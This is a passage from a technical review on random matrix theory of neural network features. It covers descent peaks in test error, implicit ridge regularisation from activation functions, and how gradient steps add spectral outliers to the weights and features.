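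In ordinary linear regression, only label noise causes this peak. Here B also diverges, so the peak appears even for a noiseless linear target. With finitely many neurons, the features cannot reproduce the target exactly, and the part they miss acts like noise in the fit.

Mei and Montanari tested this with ReLU features, three samples per input dimension and a noiseless linear target of variance one. They used λ = 10⁻⁸, which is effectively zero, and λ = 10⁻³, and averaged the results over 20 random networks at several input dimensions. The simulations agreed closely with the theory. The table gives values from the formula for this case, and its V column shows what label noise of variance one would add.

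| n1/m | B, no ridge | V, no ridge | B, λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 | 0.045 |
| infinite | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.029 |

The tiny penalty removes the peak and barely raises the test error elsewhere. In Mei and Montanari's plots, the test error falls steadily with width if the best penalty is chosen at each width. They also prove that at zero penalty both B and V decrease with width once n1 exceeds m.

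### The nonlinear part as a ridge penalty

Wang and Zhu's result for very wide networks already included an effective penalty κ. The mean of K explains where it comes from. With a penalty δ_K = δm/n1 added to K,

K + δ_K·I ≈ θ2·(XᵀX/n0 + κI), with κ = (θ1 − θ2 + δ_K)/θ2.

The similarity between a new sample x and a training sample x_μ is about θ2·x·x_μ/n0. The noise features are uncorrelated between samples, so they add only to the diagonal of K, as a ridge penalty does, and leave the similarities to new samples unchanged. The network therefore makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty κ. Even at δ = 0 the penalty is κ₀, an effect Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularisation.

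This also tells us when an explicit penalty helps. Let ρ = F₁²/(F_{>1}² + σ²) be the signal-to-noise ratio. If the linear part of the target points in a random direction, the covariance of the training targets is proportional to XᵀX/n0 + (1/ρ)·I, so the best penalty is κ = 1/ρ. The network cannot go below κ₀. Zero explicit ridge is therefore best when

ρ ≥ θ2/(θ1 − θ2),

and otherwise a positive penalty is best. The threshold is about 1.8 for the sign function, 2.75 for ReLU and 13 for tanh. Mei and Montanari prove that such a threshold exists, in a more complicated form that reduces to this one. (The formal statement in their paper has the two cases swapped, but the text and plots agree with the condition here.)

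A wide network that fits its training data perfectly can be optimal, but only because its activation function already regularises it. If the noise from the activation function is below a threshold, tuning the penalty δ gives the same test error whichever function is used. Above the threshold, the noise is too large, and no δ ≥ 0 can reduce it.

### Further peaks

A second peak can appear when the number of samples varies with the width fixed. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* attributes this peak to the linear part of f. In a linear network with n1 > n0, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue reaches zero at m = n0. In a nonlinear network, the noise part keeps the eigenvalues away from zero at m = n0, but if f is nearly linear, the implicit penalty κ₀ is small and a soft peak remains. For a very wide tanh network, V is about 0.6 at m = n0/2, 1.4 at m = n0 and 0.8 at m = 2n0. For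 ReLU, the values are 0.27, 0.44 and 0.42, so there is hardly a peak.

The paper compares |x|, ReLU, tanh and the linear function in simulations with 100 inputs, 1000 neurons and noise five times as strong as the signal. More strongly nonlinear functions gave a higher peak at m = n1 and a lower one at m = n0. Averaging the predictions of ten networks, or raising the ridge penalty, reduced the peak at m = n1 but barely affected the one at m = n0. The peak at m = n0 comes entirely from label noise, whereas the one at m = n1 also comes from the randomness of the weights.

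Adlam and Pennington found another kind of extra peak when all the weights are trained, at least in the approximation where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. The part of this kernel that comes from W has rank at most n0n1, and the part that comes from the readout has rank at most n1. One peak therefore appears near n0n1 = m, where W has as many weights as there are samples, and another can appear near n1 = m. In a simulation with 24,000 samples and 3000 inputs, these conditions correspond to widths of 8 and 24,000 neurons. The second peak is only a bump, because the part from W adds a multiple of the identity to K and so acts as an extra ridge penalty. When they shrank the readout weights, which weakens this term, the bump became a sharp spike.

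Both peaks appeared again in ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, with 6000 samples and 750 inputs. Infinite width was often best, but in one noisy example with 6000 inputs, the lowest test error was at a width between the two peaks.

### Losses other than the squared error

Ridge regression has a closed-form solution, so its errors reduce to traces of random matrices. Other losses, such as the logistic loss for classification, have no such solution, and the singular values and vectors of Y do not directly give the errors. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that the signal-plus-noise model still gives the right training and test errors in the proportional limit.

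Proofs of Gaussian equivalence replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one training sample at a time, and show that the total change vanishes. Each replacement has little effect because the prediction for a sample is a weighted sum of many neuron outputs. If no single readout weight dominates, a central limit theorem makes this sum nearly Gaussian, jointly with the projection of the input on which the target depends. The loss is then nearly the same for both kinds of features. The limiting test error depends on the trained readout only through the variance of its predictions and their covariance with that projection.

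The theorem requires Gaussian inputs and weights, a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, and an odd f with three bounded derivatives. These conditions exclude ReLU, but Hu and Lu expect the result to hold for it too. In a simulation with ReLU and the squared loss, the two models already had very similar errors with 200 inputs and 600 samples. Their errors also agreed for tanh with the logistic loss. Wen and colleagues show that the equivalence can fail when n1 and m grow like n0².

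### Memorising and generalising

Pennington and Worah concluded from the training error that functions with small θ2 have more capacity, and suggested that they might therefore be useful. But in the setting of the first table (n0 = n1 = m, θ1 = 1 and δ = 0.1), the functions that memorise better have higher test error. On a noiseless linear target of variance one, the test error is 0.45 for a linear network, 0.60 for tanh, 0.95 for ReLU and 2.14 for |x|.

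The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different parts of the features. The noise part gives each training sample a nearly unique pattern, to which the readout can fit any target. A new sample has a new pattern, so what the readout learned from the old ones does not help predict its target. Only the signal part relates new samples to old ones. If θ2 tends to zero in the formula for the test error, B tends to 1 + V. The network then learns none of the linear target and adds the variance of its own fit, so its test error can never be lower than that of predicting zero. An activation function with θ2 = 0 can still be useful where the network can learn more than the linear part of the target, as when the numbers of samples and neurons are of order n0², or where the data have strong structure.

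In the proportional limit, a good network needs both parts to memorise and generalise. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a task that explicitly requires both abilities. A share 1 − ε of the training labels follows a rule, the sign of a linear function of the input. The remaining labels are random signs, which stand for facts that the network must memorise. They measure how often the classifier gets the rule wrong on new inputs and the facts wrong when it sees them again.

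In the main example, ε = 0.1 and there are about 2.2 samples per input dimension. With the squared loss and a ridge penalty tuned to minimise the rule error, a linear classifier and very wide networks with erf and ReLU features all reach a rule error of 0.208. The best possible rule error for any method is 0.201. No penalty gives the linear classifier reasonably low error on both the rule and the facts, but the wide networks can memorise every fact with zero penalty and still apply the rule well.

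How well they do so depends on θ2/θ1. Fitting every label exactly requires δ = 0, while the lowest rule error requires κ = 1/ρ, so a wide network achieves both only if κ₀ = 1/ρ. The labels have variance one, of which the linear part accounts for (1 − ε)²·2/π. The condition therefore becomes

θ2/θ1 = (1 − ε)²·2/π,

which is about 0.52 in the example. ReLU, with a ratio of 0.73, comes close. At zero penalty its rule error is 0.212 by the formulas above, compared with 0.221 for erf, whose ratio is 0.91. The more facts the network has to store, the smaller θ2 should be. If all the labels follow the rule, the ideal ratio is 2/π, which is the ratio of the sign function.

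## How long does the initial spectrum remain a guide once training starts?

The results so far assume that the weights W are independent of the data. The first gradient update of W breaks this assumption, because the gradient depends on the inputs and the labels. Small updates leave the bulk of M's spectrum almost unchanged, but the predictions of test error fail before the bulk changes much, because even a small change in W can create an outlier whose eigenvector contains information about the labels.

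### How far the weights can move before the bulk does

Suppose training changes W by ΔW. Let ‖·‖ be the square root of the sum of squared entries, and let L be the steepest slope of f. Each entry of Y changes by at most L times the change in its weighted sum. A standard inequality then bounds the root-mean-square change in the singular values of Y/√m by

L·(1 + √φ)·‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

for noise inputs. The bound holds even if ΔW depends on the data, so the bulk keeps its initial shape as long as the relative change in the weights tends to zero.

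A much smaller change in the weights can produce outliers. A rank-one change to W with largest singular value β√n0 creates an outlier in WWᵀ/n0 once β⁴ > n1/n0. With 1000 inputs, neurons and samples, this is a change of only 3.2% in the Frobenius norm of W. For ReLU, such a change moves the singular values of Y/√m by at most about 0.06.

### What trained networks show

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained the same two-layer tanh network, with 1000 inputs and 1500 neurons, on 2000 samples in four ways. The target was mainly a softplus function of one input direction, with label noise. For comparison, they computed the test error of regression with the neural tangent kernel at initialisation, which describes a network whose features never change.

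| Training method | Learning rate | Spectra after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | same bulk, one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Regression with the initial kernel | – | fixed | 0.319 |

Wang and colleagues prove that under gradient descent with a small constant learning rate, the limiting spectra of W, K and the neural tangent kernel stay the same throughout training. In their experiments with a large learning rate, the initial theory still described the bulk of the spectrum but no longer predicted the test error. Training with Adam produced a heavy tail and the lowest test error, but their other experiments rule out heavy tails in the weights as a cause of good generalisation.

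Whether the features stay fixed during training depends on how the output is scaled as well as on width. When the output is divided by √n1, as in this network, a network much wider than its sample size can fit the data while each weight barely moves. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* contrasts this with mean-field scaling, which divides the output by n1 and raises the learning rate to match. The features then change by an amount that does not depend on width.

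Fan and Wang first used Adam to train a network with three hidden layers of 800 neurons on 1000 samples in 800 dimensions. The target was the output of a single neuron. After 300 epochs, the bulk of K had stretched and large outliers had appeared. The two leading eigenvectors accounted for 96% of the variance of the training labels.

Fan and Wang's second network had four hidden layers of 1000 neurons and was trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They removed the five leading principal components of the images so that the initial eigenvectors would carry little information about the classes. A linear classifier fitted to the best rank-two approximation of the features classified 51.4% of the training images correctly before the network was trained and 96.8% afterwards.

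Both measurements use the training labels, so memorisation could explain part of the alignment. It cannot explain all of it, because the full networks also did well on new data, with an R² of 0.81 for the single neuron and an accuracy of 85.3% for the images.

### Why one gradient step adds a single direction to the weights

The theory of trained features is most complete for a single gradient step. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits 2m samples into halves. It uses the first half to take one gradient step on W, keeping the readout at its small random initial values, and the second half to fit the readout by ridge regression. The updated W is independent of the second half, so random matrix theory applies again.

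Let the target be g(u·x) plus noise, where u is a unit vector and g has Hermite coefficients b₁, b₂, …. Let q_i/√n1 be the initial readout weight of neuron i, up to a common scale, with q_i a standard Gaussian number. The network's initial output is negligible, so the gradient for neuron i is proportional to

q_i · (1/m) Σ_μ y_μ f′(z_iμ) x_μ,

where z_iμ is the neuron's weighted sum on sample μ. If we replace f′ by its Gaussian mean a₁, every neuron moves along the same direction, p = Xy/m, by an amount proportional to q_i. The variation of f′ around its mean contributes a matrix whose largest singular value is smaller by a factor of about √n1. The update is therefore nearly rank one.

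The vector p is a noisy estimate of u. Its squared length and its squared cosine with u are

|p|² ≈ b₁² + φ·Var(y), cos² ≈ b₁²/|p|²,

where Var(y) includes the label noise. With a unit linear coefficient, label variance 2 and φ = 0.3, cos² is 0.625. If b₁ = 0, as for an even target, p is unrelated to u and the step learns nothing about the target.

The rank-one update also depends on the activation function, and it vanishes if θ2 = 0, because then a₁ = 0. Activation functions with θ2 = 0 are the ones that keep the spectrum fixed through many layers, so networks that use them cannot learn a direction from the first step in this way.

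### Steps of fixed size

If the step size η stays fixed as the network grows, the update has strength β = a₁η|p| and creates at most one outlier. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* gives the exact threshold for the outlier when f and g have no quadratic component and unit Gaussian variance. The outlier must first appear in WWᵀ/n0, which requires β⁴ > n1/n0. It must then remain an outlier after f is applied, as an outlier in the data must, but with the roles of neurons and samples swapped. Any fixed number of steps is equivalent to one step whose size is the sum of theirs.

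In one of the paper's simulations, with 1600 inputs, 2400 neurons and 2000 samples, f and g were both the error function. Without label noise, the formulas give thresholds of η ≈ 0.88 for the weights and η ≈ 1.26 for the features. At a total step size of 2, the spectrum on fresh test data had a single outlier, whose eigenvector was aligned with the test labels. This alignment grows with the total step size and the number of training samples.

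Training can also reverse the loss of signal through random layers. In deep tanh networks on data with two clusters, the alignment between the leading eigenvector of K and the class labels falls from layer to layer at initialisation. After 50 steps of gradient descent, this alignment could instead increase from layer to layer.

### Larger steps and several outliers

Suppose now that η grows like m^α, with α between 0 and 1/2. On a fresh sample x, the update shifts the weighted sum z of neuron i by

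ε = η·a₁·q_i·s/√n1, with s = p·x.

We can expand f in powers of ε and replace each derivative by its Gaussian mean:

f(z + ε) ≈ f(z) + a₁ε + (a₂/√2)·ε² + (a₃/√6)·ε³ + ….

The kth term is a product of q_iᵏ, which depends only on the neuron, and sᵏ, which depends only on the sample, so it adds a rank-one matrix to Y. A single direction in the weights can therefore produce several outliers in the features.

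Up to constants, the kth matrix has a singular value larger than those of the bulk by a factor of ηᵏ/n1^((k−1)/2). If η scales as n1^α, this factor grows with the network when α > (k−1)/(2k). The thresholds for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8.

| α | η = m^α at m = 1000 | Outliers added | Functions of s they carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | 1 | s |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | 2 | s, s² |
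| 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13.3 | 3 | s, s², s³ |
| approaching 1/2 | approaching 31.6 | no upper limit | all powers |

Moniri and colleagues prove that Y equals the untrained feature matrix plus these terms, up to an error that is negligible compared with the bulk. The leading eigenvectors of K then span the same space as the listed powers of s. The kth outlier appears only if a_k ≠ 0, so tanh, which has a₂ = 0, produces no quadratic outlier.

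The bound on the singular values explains why the bulk does not move. The relative change in the weights is of order m^(α−1/2), which tends to zero when α < 1/2.

With centred ReLU, 300 inputs, 500 neurons, 1000 samples and η = 1000^0.29 ≈ 7.4, the simulated feature matrix had two outliers, as predicted. However, the table shows that the regimes are narrow at this size, so constant factors can easily blur them. Moniri and colleagues also note that the errors may converge slowly.

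### What the new outliers add to the test error

The Gaussian equivalent of the feature matrix fails after such a step, but only because of the outliers. Moniri and colleagues show that one can keep the added terms exactly and replace only the untrained part by signal plus noise without changing the limiting errors. With one outlier, the test error falls by

Γ₁·b₁²·cos²,

and with two outliers it falls by a further

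Γ₂·b₂²·cos⁴.

The factors Γ₁ and Γ₂ do not depend on the target. The powers of the cosine arise because the best prediction from s explains a share cos² of the variance of the linear part but only cos⁴ of the variance of h₂(u·x). With cos² = 0.625, cos⁴ is 39%.

The first outlier therefore improves the fit only to the linear part of the target, which random features can already learn in part. The second lets the network learn a quadratic part, which random features cannot learn at all in the proportional limit. This still requires b₁ ≠ 0, because otherwise the step does not find the direction u.

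To test this, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets with the same linear part and the same total variance. The remaining variance came from label noise in one and from a quadratic function of u·x in the other. As the step size grew, the two test errors fell together up to about α = 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the error for the quadratic target fell below the error for the noisy one. In the limit, the error is constant within each regime and drops at the thresholds.

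### The largest step

At α = 1/2 the shift ε is of order one, so no power of it is negligible and the relative change in the weights no longer vanishes. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) solves this case when the batch for the gradient step is much larger than n0, which makes p align fully with u.

Let κ = u·x. A neuron then computes f(z + tκ), where t depends on its initial readout weight. For the sine, averaging over z gives

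E[sin(z + tκ)] = √θ2·sin(tκ), E[z·sin(z + tκ)] = √θ2·cos(tκ).

The strength of the linear component is now θ2·cos²(tκ), which varies from sample to sample and vanishes at tκ = π/2. The feature also has a mean that depends on κ, so a single pair θ1, θ2 can no longer describe the bulk. A system of equations replaces the quartic. These equations average over κ, much as those for networks with mixed activation functions average over neurons.

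Dandi and colleagues' main example is a ReLU network with 0.8 samples per input dimension and the target sin(κ). One large training step widened the bulk of its spectrum and lengthened the tail. The varying means also produced outliers of order n0. This gives a solvable example of why training can lengthen the tail, as in the Adam experiment above, although the Adam network took many small steps.

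The same equations give the test error exactly. The readout can now learn nonlinear functions of κ, but the initial readout weights determine which ones. If these weights are all equal, every neuron has the same t, and the network can express only a narrow family of functions. With an error-function activation, for example, these are all monotonic sigmoid functions of κ. Dandi and colleagues simulated 2048 ReLU neurons with a tanh target and initial readout weights that took one, two or four different values. The test error was markedly lower with more than one value, and the theory matched the averages over five runs.

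The theorem requires an odd f, Gaussian data and finitely many readout values. The large batch also matters because, if the batch size is only proportional to n0, the part of the update outside the direction p does not behave like the uniform noise that earlier work assumed.

### A second step

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, add a second step on W, with sizes of order n1^α₁ and n1^α₂. After the first step, f′ depends on the shift ε, so the second gradient contains a rank-one term for each power of ε. The kth term has a size of order n1^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), which does not vanish as long as

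k ≤ α₂/(1/2 − α₁).

If α₁ + α₂ < 1/2, no k satisfies this condition, and the second step adds no new kind of direction. If both steps also use the same data, they are equivalent to one step of size η₁ + η₂.

The new directions are Xỹ/m, where ỹ_μ = y_μ·s_μᵏ and s_μ is the linear prediction from the first step. If the second step uses the same samples, s_μ includes the term φ·y_μ, because sample μ contributed to p. The new directions therefore depend on higher powers of the labels, which can correlate with u even when the labels do not. With fresh samples, s_μ lacks this term, and the weights never align with a direction for which b₁ = 0.

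Moniri and Hassani tested this with tanh activation and the target (u·x)³ − 3u·x, which has no linear part, using input dimension 14,000, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 samples. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, the condition allows k = 1 and k = 2. The k = 1 term requires the activation f to have a quadratic component, which tanh lacks, so only k = 2 should add an outlier to the one from the first step. The simulation showed the expected two outliers. The second outlier's singular vector aligned with u when both steps used the same data, but not when the second step used fresh data.

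These results describe the spectrum of W. Nobody has yet worked out the spectrum of Y or the test error after two such steps.

### Longer training and larger tasks

In some realistic networks, the bulk of the weight spectrum stays fixed over thousands of training steps while a few outliers grow. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* found this in convolutional networks with residual connections trained on CIFAR-10 under mean-field scaling. The bulk kept its initial Marchenko–Pastur law, and the outliers grew in nearly the same way at widths from 256 to 2048.

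The initial spectrum was not a reliable guide after training in two larger tasks. In a residual network of width 256 trained on ImageNet, the bulk of the weight spectrum shifted left and a tail grew beyond its initial edge. The spectra of language models trained on 4 billion tokens changed even more, at every width tested.

The paper attributes the difference to the number of outputs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, whereas the language models have a width of around 768 and predict one of about 50,000 tokens. Each output can add its own direction to the weight update. If the number of outputs is comparable to the width, these directions together can change W by a fixed fraction of its norm, which is enough to move the bulk. The supporting calculation, for a linear network after a single step, shows that many outputs can reshape the bulk, but not that they are the only cause in a trained language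 model.
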